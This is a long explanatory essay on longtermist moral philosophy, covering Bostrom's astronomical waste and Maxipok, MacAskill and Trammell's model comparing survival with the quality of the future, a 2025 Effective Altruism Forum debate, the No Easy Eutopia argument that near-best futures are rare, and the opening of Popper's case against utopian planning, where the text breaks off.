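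The figure is much larger if minds can run as software. Bostrom cites estimates that the resources around one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. One star could then support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38, so each second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. A civilisation with one billion years to use them would lose only 1% of that time by starting ten million years late. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a delay of a century would be worth it if it cut the risk by one in ten million. He tells utilitarians to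 make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

The argument also applies to people who value friendship or beauty as well as pleasure. They only have to think that some important part of what is good keeps adding up as more people enjoy it, and that good things don't matter much less because they happen later. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry from the Effective Altruism Forum, writers who use Bostrom's phrase now usually mean the value lost if humanity never expands into space or expands badly, rather than the value lost through delay.

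### All or nothing

Bostrom's calculation compares the value of settling the stars sooner with the value of making it more likely that humanity settles them at all. He assumes that the settlers' lives will be worth living, but the result doesn't otherwise depend on how good their civilisation is. These are the only two ways to improve the future if the civilisation's quality is fixed. If quality can vary, making the civilisation 1% better is worth as much as a 1% relative increase in the chance that it exists.

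Elsewhere Bostrom proposes "Maxipok", a rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule gives no reason to turn an OK future into a superb one, which hardly matters if nearly every OK future is superb already.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls this hidden premise "Dichotomy". It is the claim that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do could bring about a future in between. Bostrom recognised that his approach depended on something like this, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories" and less useful when they vary continuously.

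He also suggested why they might fall into two categories. Many civilisations that start out good enough might move closer and closer to the best possible course. A society that mistreated animals but allowed free debate, for example, would have millions of years to notice its mistake.

*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a civilisation can survive without improving morally. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to arguments that could change his mind. Different groups might also control different parts of space. If half of them used their resources very well and the other half wasted theirs, the future would be worth about half of what it could have been.

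A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post summarising the paper, points out that dividing space among vast numbers of groups might make Dichotomy more plausible. Good and bad groups would average out, so every surviving future would be worth about the same. But they would average out only if the groups made different mistakes. If they all inherited the belief that software can't suffer, adding more groups wouldn't cancel out the error. Even if the average were the same in every future, it could be well below the best possible outcome.

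Two other defences of Dichotomy depend on how value grows with resources. The first is that value may have a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would reach. The second is that one use of resources may be so much better than the rest that every other future is nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first and are undecided about the second, but they think dividing resources among groups would undermine Dichotomy even if the second were true.

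### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives a simple model in which quality can vary. Let S be the probability that humanity avoids being committed to a near-zero future by 2100, and let F be the expected value of the future if it does. Near-zero means within a tenth of a percentage point of zero, where a best feasible future is worth 100%. The expected value of the long-term future is then

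S × F + (1 − S) × (almost nothing) ≈ S × F

The model leaves out what happens before 2100. It also assumes that nobody can now change the chance of surviving later centuries, and that F is positive.

MacAskill's main example uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.08. Eliminating the risk of not surviving would raise S to 1, and making every surviving future as good as possible would raise F to 1. The gains would be

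Solving Surviving: F × (1 − S) = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Solving Flourishing: S × (1 − F) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Solving Flourishing is therefore worth 36 times as much as eliminating the risk. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as that, since both would bring the expected value to 0.1.

The general ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), and it is very sensitive to the inputs:

| S | F | Gain from solving Surviving | Gain from solving Flourishing | Ratio |
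|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Forethought considers ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and estimates the ratio at around 100. The ratio falls below 1, making Surviving the bigger problem, exactly when F is greater than S, that is, when humanity is further from certain survival than surviving futures are, on average, from the best feasible one.

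In MacAskill's example, the gains from solving each problem alone add up to 0.74, but solving both would raise the value of the future by 0.92. The extra 0.18 comes from futures that people would have to both save and improve. If Flourishing were already solved, eliminating the remaining risk would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.02, so progress on either problem makes the other more important.

The ratio also depends on how we compare improvements. Adding one percentage point to F is worth 8 times as much as adding one to S, but closing 1% of the gap between F and 100% is worth 36 times as much as doing the same for S. Forethought prefers the second comparison, but neither measures how much a year of work or a million dollars would achieve.

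Forethought also considers that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation. That would make S higher than it first appears. Aliens might also settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did, which Forethought considers about as likely as not. Suppose aliens would use half the resources we would have used, would use them as well as we would, and would split them with us if we met. Some of what a surviving humanity achieved would then have happened anyway, so an F of 10% would fall to about 7.7%. On these assumptions the change is modest, but it makes Flourishing a slightly bigger problem relative to Surviving.

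### Which worlds a rescue saves

Trammell noticed another reason why saving the world may be worth less than it seems. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, the world was probably in danger. A world in danger may be badly run in other ways too, so its future could be worse than average.

In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best. A badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average risk is therefore 20%, and the average future is worth 10%. But 38 of every 40 catastrophes, or 95%, would happen in badly run worlds. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the expected value of the future she saves is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, which makes the rescue about a fifth as valuable as the 10% average suggests.

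The size of the effect depends on how different the two worlds are. If the well-run world had a 15% risk and a future worth 12%, and the badly run one had a 25% risk and a future worth 8%, the averages would be the same as before. But the future the rescuer saved would be worth 9.5%, so the correction would hardly matter.

A rescued world's future could even be better than average. Forethought considers the possibility that computers could run far more efficient programs than anyone has yet written. AI would then be more dangerous, because it could become powerful very quickly, but a good future would also be better, because the same computers could support more of value. Forethought thinks this matters less than the tendency for danger and bad management to go together, but admits that this is debatable. Trammell's point is a good reason not to assume that a rescued world would have an average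 future, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

### What extra effort could achieve

A large problem may be a poor one to work on if thousands of people already are or if nobody can solve it. Effective altruists therefore also consider a problem's neglectedness (how little effort it already receives) and its tractability (how much progress more effort would bring). If each doubling of effort solves the same fraction of a problem, an extra dollar does ten times as much good when others are spending a tenth as much.

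Forethought expects Flourishing to stay more neglected than Surviving because people already have strong reasons to avoid catastrophe. The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a disaster that killed everyone in the country would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans. They probably wouldn't spend that much, but they might spend far more than they do now if the danger became obvious. Few people would pay anything to ensure that distant star systems are put to their best use. Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as Surviving.

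This estimate is more plausible for some projects than others. Environmentalists, socialists and libertarians have all tried to make the future better, and some of their efforts may have lasting effects. Forethought argues that even a popular cause can contain neglected problems. Many people oppose dictatorship, for instance, but few work on preventing AI-assisted military coups. That is a good reason to look for neglected projects, but some ways of preventing extinction may be just as neglected.

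MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case. A foundation that wants to reduce the risk of a pandemic can pay for stockpiles of protective equipment without asking anyone's permission. Settling how nations divide up space, or what rights digital minds have, requires laws and perhaps treaties, which some people would resist out of self-interest. Future AI systems might also do this work better, or might arrive before today's efforts achieve anything.

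Forethought is optimistic mainly because other problems once seemed equally hopeless. A decade ago, it says, people who wanted to reduce the risk of AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate. Researchers then proposed more promising approaches, and dozens of organisations now work on the problem. People can also start with smaller versions of future problems. Rules about who may mine asteroids, for example, could set precedents for dividing up other star systems.

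Forethought also argues that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. If doubling the effort normally solves 10% of a problem, doubling the effort on one ten times less tractable solves 1%. Solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original effort. Forethought thinks few solvable problems are much harder than that.

But this argument assumes that extra effort moves things in the right direction. Someone who tries to improve life in the year 10,000 may have no idea whether she is making it better or worse. A treaty on space might protect future people, or it might bind them to a rule that would have been better if written later. If helpful and harmful effects are equally likely and equally large, the expected progress is zero, however large or neglected the problem is.

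Forethought estimates that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on Surviving, which roughly cancels out its estimate of how much more neglected Flourishing is. It also puts the difference in scale at about 100, so its figures imply that an extra dollar would do about 100 times as much good if spent on Flourishing. Yet it concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark". The caution is sensible, because a single tractability estimate for work ranging from digital rights to space law is little more than a guess. MacAskill is not confident that Flourishing deserves higher priority.

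### When safety makes the future worse

Improving the odds of survival can reduce the quality of what survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which there is a 1% risk that terrorists will use biological weapons to kill everyone on Earth this century. Governments could eliminate the risk by forming a strong world government, but doing so would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

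*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of any such action into two parts. Let P₀ and P₁ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without and with the action, and let V₀ and V₁ be the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The total effect is

(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀)

The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in the quality of the future that remains. If the future is worth 1 without the world government, the result is

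(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Bostrom's rule favours forming the world government, since losing 5% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe. But the expected loss is five times the expected gain. If the government reduced the future's value by less than 1%, forming it would be the better choice.

The example shows that the rule can lead to bad choices, but not that it often does. The example also assumes that the government lasts as long as civilisation does. If it collapsed after two centuries, the loss would be tiny compared with the value of the remaining future, and preventing extinction would easily be worth it. Improving Flourishing likewise depends on whether people can make changes that last.

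### The 2025 forum debate

Before MacAskill published his series, members of the Effective Altruism Forum held *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. They debated whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive. In *Announcing*, the organisers explained that readers would vote by placing an avatar on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree". Their wrap-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as a picture. The voters' reasons are more informative than the result, because a poll of volunteers from one community is weak evidence about who was right.

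*Existential Choices Debate Week* reports that the discussion kept returning to what anyone could do to make the future better, apart from making sure there was one. Several participants accepted that quality might be more important but voted for preventing extinction because they saw more ways to do it. Others argued that extinction is one of the few events whose effects would certainly last. One was uneasy about shaping the future beyond preventing extinction, because ideals that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad today.

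A forum user called jackva thought comparing survival with quality was unhelpful, because few projects predictably improve one without the other. Preventing a nuclear war, for example, could make extinction less likely and also leave a more cooperative world. This is a good reason not to label every project as serving only survival or only quality. But it is less helpful with a choice like the one about world government, where improving one makes the other worse.

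The debate also drew the line between S and F slightly differently from MacAskill. The organisers defined "our extinction" as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. If machines wiped out humanity and then built a civilisation worth almost nothing, MacAskill would count that as a failure to survive. Under the organisers' definition, intelligent life might not have gone extinct, so preventing the takeover could count as improving the future. Many people who voted for better futures could therefore have been voting for work that MacAskill classes under Surviving.

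### When survival should come first

Someone who is very pessimistic about survival has good reason to reject MacAskill's priorities, but if F is as low as he thinks, the pessimism has to be extreme. With F at 10%, Surviving becomes the bigger problem only when the risk this century exceeds 90%. Smaller increases in the risk still weaken his case. At a 50% risk, the ratio falls from 36 to 9, and a modest difference in tractability could make survival the better thing to work on.

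Some people think AI will probably kill everyone, but that if developers learned to align it with what people want, it would help humanity build a nearly ideal future. If S is 0.2 and F is 0.9, solving Surviving is worth 36 times as much as solving Flourishing, the reverse of MacAskill's example. So people who seem to disagree about the risk from AI can also disagree about what people would do with safe AI.

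Protecting people alive today is another reason to care about survival. If extinction would kill eight billion people, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. The model excludes these lives because it covers only what happens after 2100. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on Surviving, and says his argument concerns only one part of morality. Someone who gives most weight to those obligations could agree with all his calculations and still work on preventing pandemics.

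People who don't think it matters whether happy people come to exist could prioritize either survival or quality. Some care only about people now alive. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that if none of those people will live to enjoy the resources of space, preventing extinction mainly saves each of them about 40 years of life, which he compares in importance to reducing poverty and disease. Others might care about the wellbeing of whoever will exist, without wanting there to be more people. They would have a strong reason to improve the lives of the enormous numbers of people who will exist if humanity survives.

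Bostrom notes a difficulty for her. Almost anything we do now will change who meets whom and when they have children, so different choices lead to different people. If an outcome can be better only when it is better for some particular person, replacing one set of happy people with a happier set is no improvement, because it benefits nobody. She would have to drop that condition and say that it is better for future people to be happier even when they are different people.

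If suffering makes F negative, raising S does harm, but improving the futures in which we survive is still good, as long as people can tell which changes are improvements. Forethought assumes that F is positive, so its ratios are no use to someone who thinks suffering will outweigh everything good.

### Flawed realisation by another name

In MacAskill's example, humanity survives but gets a future worth only a tenth of the best feasible one. If a mature civilisation were permanently stuck at that level, that would arguably be what Bostrom calls flawed realisation, and so an existential catastrophe.

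A commenter on *Against Maxipok* similarly suggests that most of the permanent arrangements that would keep us from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, preventing them already falls under Bostrom's rule, and MacAskill would have found a neglected kind of existential risk rather than an alternative to reducing existential risk. Forethought defines existential risk more narrowly because it thinks people use the term that way in practice.

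The choice of definition can change the ratio enormously. F is an average, so an F of about 10% could mean that every surviving civilisation reaches about 10% of the best, or that one in ten reaches 100% and the other nine reach 0.2% each. In the second case, S would stay at 0.8 and the ratio would be about 35. But if those nine reached only 0.05% each, and were committed to that by 2100, they would fall within Forethought's near-zero range and no longer count as surviving. S would then fall to 0.08 and F would rise to 1. Solving Flourishing would be worth nothing, although the future would be almost exactly as valuable as before and the same projects would improve it.

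Someone who compares projects by expected value doesn't have to decide which outcomes are OK, but someone who follows Bostrom's rule does. If she counts any future worth more than 1% of the best as OK, the rule gives her no reason to care whether humanity gets 10% or 100%. If she counts only futures worth at least 50% as OK, she will prefer a 60% chance of a future worth 50% to a 40% chance of the best one, with nothing otherwise in either case. The gamble she prefers has the lower expected value, 30% rather than 40%. Wherever she draws the line, the rule ignores differences between futures on the same side of it.

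Bostrom might reply that he offered only a rule of thumb, and a commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that we should judge the rule by how often it is good advice compared with the alternatives. Another commenter points out that rival powers such as America, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a strong practical argument for the rule, at least as a basis for international agreements.

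MacAskill and Assadi would replace Bostrom's rule with broader advice to avoid harmful lock-ins and improve any that happen. They suggest working on events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. As the first commenter notes, they don't directly argue that people would do better following this advice than following Bostrom's rule. To show that, they would need good estimates of how much particular projects could improve the future, which nobody has for most work on Flourishing.

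## How narrow the range of very good futures is

MacAskill's case for working on the quality of the future depends on his low estimate of Flourishing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that hardly any of the futures in which humanity survives are close to the best.

The essay compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew might get there because the island is large and close, or because they navigate well. The essay considers only the island's size, meaning how many of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A mostly great future is at least half as valuable as a best feasible one. Even if few futures are that good, reaching one isn't necessarily hard. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because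 engineers set out to build them.

### What common-sense utopia could be missing

People in common-sense utopia are free and happy, and can choose among many cultures. Science keeps advancing without endangering anyone, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the term "easygoing liberalism" for the view that abundance and freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future, whatever people do with them.

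History gives some reason to doubt that a society will be very good just because it is rich. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and often even the victims didn't realise that these were wrong. Many people think we are making errors on that scale today. Someone who cares about animals can point to the tens of billions that live in misery on farms each year, an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality. If any one of them is right, a rich society can lose much of its potential value without most of its members noticing.

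Common-sense utopia might contain hidden errors of the same kind, and the first might be its size. It uses one solar system, while the part of the universe that people could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies. If more good lives make a better world, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system of them. The citizens would have no reason to notice the error, because a larger population wouldn't make any of them better off.

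A larger civilisation would have to decide who gets the rest of space, and the first wave of settlers may capture nearly everything anyone will ever be able to use. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a handful of people could end up owning most of it. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid that, but many owners might waste their shares or do harm with them. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of space as a nature reserve, but anyone who prefers a planet of flourishing lives to a barren rock would consider that an enormous waste. Whatever people decide, some moral views will probably imply that it was a catastrophe.

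People could also give too little weight to later generations. Suppose they value each year 2% less than the year before, and can gain one unit of value in 2101 at the cost of half a unit in every year from 2300 until a million years have passed. By their reckoning the cost is only about 0.44 units, so they accept. If later years matter as much as earlier ones, they have given up about half a million units to gain one. (A footnote in MacAskill's collected series has a similar example, but its losses begin in 2250, and at 2% they would slightly outweigh the gain.)

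A generally free society might also ban the most valuable things it could have, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. Bostrom suggests that some of the best emotions may require a different kind of brain. If he is right, a society could outlaw such brains because it thought them unnatural, and be perfectly content.

These examples show that contentment is poor evidence that nothing is missing, but not that common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future. Its small size is a serious loss only if additional good lives keep making the world better, and a ban is a serious loss only if it rules out something much better than what people already enjoy. A civilisation could also lose a great deal by worrying too much, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people obsessed with avoiding moral error might become meddling and paranoid.

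They also offer a psychological reason why a near-best future can seem closer than it is. People often think that life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, then want something else once they get it. Similarly, people who grew used to common-sense utopia might see a lot of room for improvement. But this habit could also lead them to underrate it, just as a millionaire can be dissatisfied with a good house.

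### Multiplying the factors

One flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future if a future's value is the product of the things that make it good rather than their sum. For example, a happy and varied population without freedom might be worth far less than an equally happy and varied one that was free.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model. Give a future a score between 0 and 1 on each of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiply the scores. Suppose there are five factors, every score is equally likely, and no score affects any other. The average score is then 0.5, and the expected value of the future is

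0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

The essay calls that last future the best feasible one, although elsewhere it defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile, where the value is about 0.64. By that stricter definition, a future is mostly great if its scores multiply to at least 0.32, and only about 0.6% of futures qualify. The median future is worth about 0.009, less than 2% of the value of the best feasible one.

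Some things do seem to work this way. A woman with money, good health and close friends may still have a life nearer to the average than to the best if she is severely depressed. But in the model, a future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.1, whichever factor is low. That is believable if the low factor is happiness but less so if it is diversity, since a happy, free civilisation with much less variety doesn't seem to have lost nine-tenths of its value.

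If high scores could fully make up for low ones, we could average the five scores instead of multiplying them, and about 62% of futures would then be mostly great. The choice between multiplying and averaging therefore matters far more than any individual score. The truth may be somewhere in between, with high scores making up for low ones on some factors but not others.

The expected value would also be higher if the factors were correlated. A society's wisdom, for example, might affect its scores on all five. If the five scores were always equal, the expected value would rise from about 0.03 to about 0.17, and 13% of futures would be mostly great, although the average score on each factor would still be 0.5. Moorhouse makes the general point about correlation in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay.

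The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. If one factor, the balance of happiness over suffering, could be anywhere from −1 to 1, the expected value would be zero. Raising the other four scores would make good futures better and bad ones worse, since a large civilisation full of misery is worse than a small one. If two factors could be negative, multiplying the scores would no longer make sense, because two negative scores give a positive product, as if a second disaster cancelled out the first.

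In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Carl Shulman argues that if the value of the future depends on very many factors, fixing one of them achieves little because the others are still wrong. In the model, perfecting one factor out of five doubles the expected value, from about 0.03 to 0.06. Perfecting one out of a hundred also doubles it, but leaves it close to zero. Shulman thinks people can gain more by protecting futures in which things would otherwise tend to go right, for example by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replies that there may be only a few factors. He adds that people could also help a society that has got everything right except one thing, or improve many factors together.

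### Easygoing and fussy views

Someone could reject how the toy model combines values, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at moral views more systematically. A moral view is easygoing if it ranks many futures as close to the best, and fussy if it ranks very few that way. As a rough test, a view is fussy if fewer than about 1% of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great without a special effort to make them so.

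"No Easy Eutopia" begins with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources, as it does for a total utilitarian. On these "linear" views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value possible. So a mostly-great future would have to use most of the resources within reach.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are far better than nearly all the others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss he felt as an epileptic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense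 as their second most intense. That is modest support. If the best use of resources were only twice as good as the second best, a civilisation that chose the second best everywhere would still be on the border of mostly great. Their better argument is that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and other kinds of mind might differ much more in what they can feel.

Putting an upper limit on value can avoid fanatical gambles, such as giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a near-best future. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, it makes little practical difference. A billionaire who finds two ten-pound notes values the second almost as much as the first, even though money matters less to her the more she has. Similarly, the universe is probably so large that it contains vast numbers of other civilisations, and humanity's contribution would be tiny compared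 with the total. Filling one more galaxy with good lives would then add almost as much value as filling the one before, so very good futures would be about as rare on this view as on a linear one. The argument fails if the rest of the universe is empty, because humanity's contribution would then be the total, and the diminishing value of each further galaxy would matter.

An easygoing view therefore has to limit the value of humanity's own contribution and ignore what exists elsewhere. Suppose x star systems' worth of good things has a value of x/(x + 1). One star system, about what common-sense utopia uses, is worth 0.5. Nine are worth 0.9, and no number is worth more than 1. Now suppose humanity settles all 10^22 stars it can reach, and everything is wonderful except for one star system's worth of misery.

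If we apply the formula to goods and bads separately, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads minus 0.5, so the future is worth only about 0.5. The one part in 10^22 that is bad has halved its value. With global wealth at about $400 trillion, that is equivalent to the whole world spending four millionths of a cent on something bad. So a future could easily contain enough good and still be almost certain to contain too much bad.

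The limit on bads also has the ugly consequence that, in a world already full of misery, any amount of further misery would count for almost nothing, so it could be worth adding for the sake of a few good lives. If we dropped the limit and counted every star system of misery as minus 0.5, two of them would cancel out all the good that humanity could ever do, and the view would be even fussier.

OscarD, another commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, finds it implausible to total goods and bads separately because it is unclear whether to add up moments, whole lives or galaxies. A happy woman with a toothache has some bad moments but not a bad life, so whether her civilisation contains any bads could depend on which unit we count.

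Alternatively, we can subtract the bads from the goods before applying the formula. The miserable star system then makes no noticeable difference. Even if 30% of the settled universe were miserable, the future would still be worth almost 1, as long as goods and bads had equal weight. This is the easygoing view Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for, but they think it has serious problems.

One problem is that a tiny change can greatly alter the value of the future. Suppose a million galaxies of misery cancel out a million galaxies of joy, so that the total value is zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise it to 0.5. OscarD suggests multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population increases. One extra star would barely affect the average, so the jump would disappear. MacAskill agrees that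 this works and says that Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind. But he thinks the other problems remain.

Ignoring the rest of the universe creates another problem. Suppose the rest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One plan adds 10 in either case, so the universe ends up worth 10 or 20. A second plan adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 21 or 10. The second plan gives the universe better prospects. But if we count only humanity's contribution, and each extra unit matters less than the one before, the first plan can rank higher because humanity contributes 10 in either case.

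Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be, but not to how bad, may also have to favour extinction. If the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst outweighs a near-certainty of the best. Limiting how bad a future can be avoids this but leads to reckless gambles. In a terrible world, it could seem worth accepting a 50% chance of vastly more suffering for a 50% chance of enough happiness to make up for the suffering so far.

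These are good reasons to doubt the easygoing view, but fussy views have problems too, including the 0.001% gamble. The fact that only one view on the list is easygoing also matters little, because we can't judge how likely each kind of view is to be true by counting how many there are. Someone might be more confident that common-sense utopia is a mostly-great future than she is about any formula for adding up value. She could reasonably doubt the other views because they imply that it isn't.

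### Averaging over rival views

Someone who can't decide between these views might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill take three views and give each a probability of one-third:

| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

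Averaged across the views, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53. A safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst futures in the table, the safety-focused option is worth 0.53 on average and the upside-focused option about minus 333. Nearly all of that loss comes from the third view, on which a 10% chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000.

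But giving the best future a value of 1 on every view is arbitrary. It is like assuming that a pound and a yen are worth the same because each is one unit of its currency. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think this method has absurd results. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the view with no limits, the best feasible future is therefore more than a billion times better than it had seemed. If its value has to stay at 1, the value of everything else on that view must shrink to match, so saving a life counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. This discovery would make the view on which size matters most almost irrelevant.

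Another method is to match the views where they seem to agree. The first and third views both add up bads without limit, so perhaps the worst future is equally bad on both. To make them match, we have to multiply the whole first column by 10,000. The upside-focused option is then worth about 1,667 on average, ten times as much as the safety-focused option, at about 167. A third method rescales each view so that the values of possible futures are equally spread out on all of them. It rates the safety-focused option only slightly higher than the upside-focused one.

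Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw strong conclusions about which method is right, but they suggest that on the more plausible methods, views that put no limit on value will have the most influence on choices between futures that are better than extinction. MacAskill makes a related point in his reply to Shulman. It is easier to get close to 100% of the best feasible value if an easygoing view is true, but that doesn't make it more important to act as if the view were true, because 100% on one view may be worth less than 1% on another.

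The matching method can give unlikely views a great deal of influence. Suppose a woman is 98% sure of the second view, on which the safety-focused option is better, and gives the other two views 1% each. On the matched scale, the upside-focused option still wins, scoring about 51 against 6. She would be accepting a 30% chance of extinction or dystopia because of a view she thinks is almost certainly false. That seems a better reason to distrust the method than to take the gamble. MacAskill's collected series mentions one possible solution. People who hold the view without limits should want influence mainly in worlds where far more value is achievable than in ours, so perhaps they should have little influence in ours.

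### What a tiny fraction means

Measuring value by gambles doesn't favour fussy views, though critics might object that the whole conclusion follows from this method. People who are reluctant to risk extinction will value common-sense utopia more highly, which makes their views more easygoing.

The objection is more damaging to the toy model, which turns scores into values without reference to gambles. A future that scores 0.5 on all five factors is worth about 5% of the best feasible one. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a gamble with a 6% chance of the best feasible future and a 94% chance of extinction would therefore be better than that future. Few people would prefer the gamble. Those who find the multiplication plausible may mean something different by "value", and they would need a further argument to show that their sense matches the definition.

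The essay also leaves out moral views on which some futures are incomparable, and MacAskill's collected series calls this a very substantive assumption. Suppose a civilisation of monks and a civilisation of explorers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Making the explorers slightly happier might still not make their civilisation better than the monks'. If many futures were like this, there could be a wide range of them that no feasible future would improve on, and the island would be larger than it appears on a single scale. Not every future would fall in that range, since a society that is less happy, less free and less varied than another is worse. The philosopher Erik Carlson has also shown that value can still be measured on some rankings that include incomparable options. But someone who thinks incomparability is common has little reason to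 trust an exact figure like 0.6%.

Linear views could have a different difficulty with comparisons. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution on which humanity's future has no defined expected value, for instance because extreme outcomes aren't rare enough for it to converge. If so, people who add up value and compare options only by expected value would have to say that no real option is ever better than another. They could still say that a galaxy of good lives is better than common-sense utopia, but not that working on the quality of the future is better than working on survival or doing nothing.

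A different complaint is that rating a wonderful world at a tiny fraction of the best misdescribes it. Moorhouse himself has acknowledged a potential "missing mood" here. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be full of joy, freedom and discovery far beyond anything people have enjoyed so far, even though the fraction makes it sound barren. The fraction measures only how much better some other future could be, and it doesn't make this one any less good.

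This is a fair answer to the objection that fussy views make happy lives worthless, but it doesn't make the 0.001% gamble more attractive. Forethought's comparison of survival with quality also has a problem, because it treats any future worth less than 0.001 as near-zero. On a linear view, if humanity had committed itself to common-sense utopia by 2100, that comparison would count a hundred billion wonderfully happy people as a failure to survive. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt linear views, and therefore to doubt much of the case that very good futures are rare.

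## The case against aiming at utopia, and the replies

Someone could rank every possible future correctly and still do terrible harm by trying to bring about the best one. Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin thought that people who set out to build a perfect society tend to sacrifice real people to it. They had different reasons, some of which count against Bostrom and MacAskill much more than others.

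### Popper's arguments

Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, begins with some reasoning that many people accept without noticing where it leads. An action is rational only if it serves some end. A politician who wants to act rationally must therefore decide what the ideal state would be like and plan a route to it. Popper calls this way of thinking "Utopianism" and argues that it leads to violence, roughly as follows:

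1. Neither science nor pure reason can establish what the ultimate ends of politics should be.
2. So people with different ideals can't always settle their differences by argument.
3. A utopian plan takes a long time, and it works only if the goal stays the same throughout.
4. So the planners have to win over or crush anyone with a rival goal.
5. People's ideas also change while the work is going on, so the planners have to suppress criticism of their own goal.

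Suppose a government spends thirty years moving people out of cities because it believes village life is best. If their children would rather live in cities, the policy has demanded thirty years of sacrifice and left the country further from what its people want. The government can then admit this or punish people for saying it.
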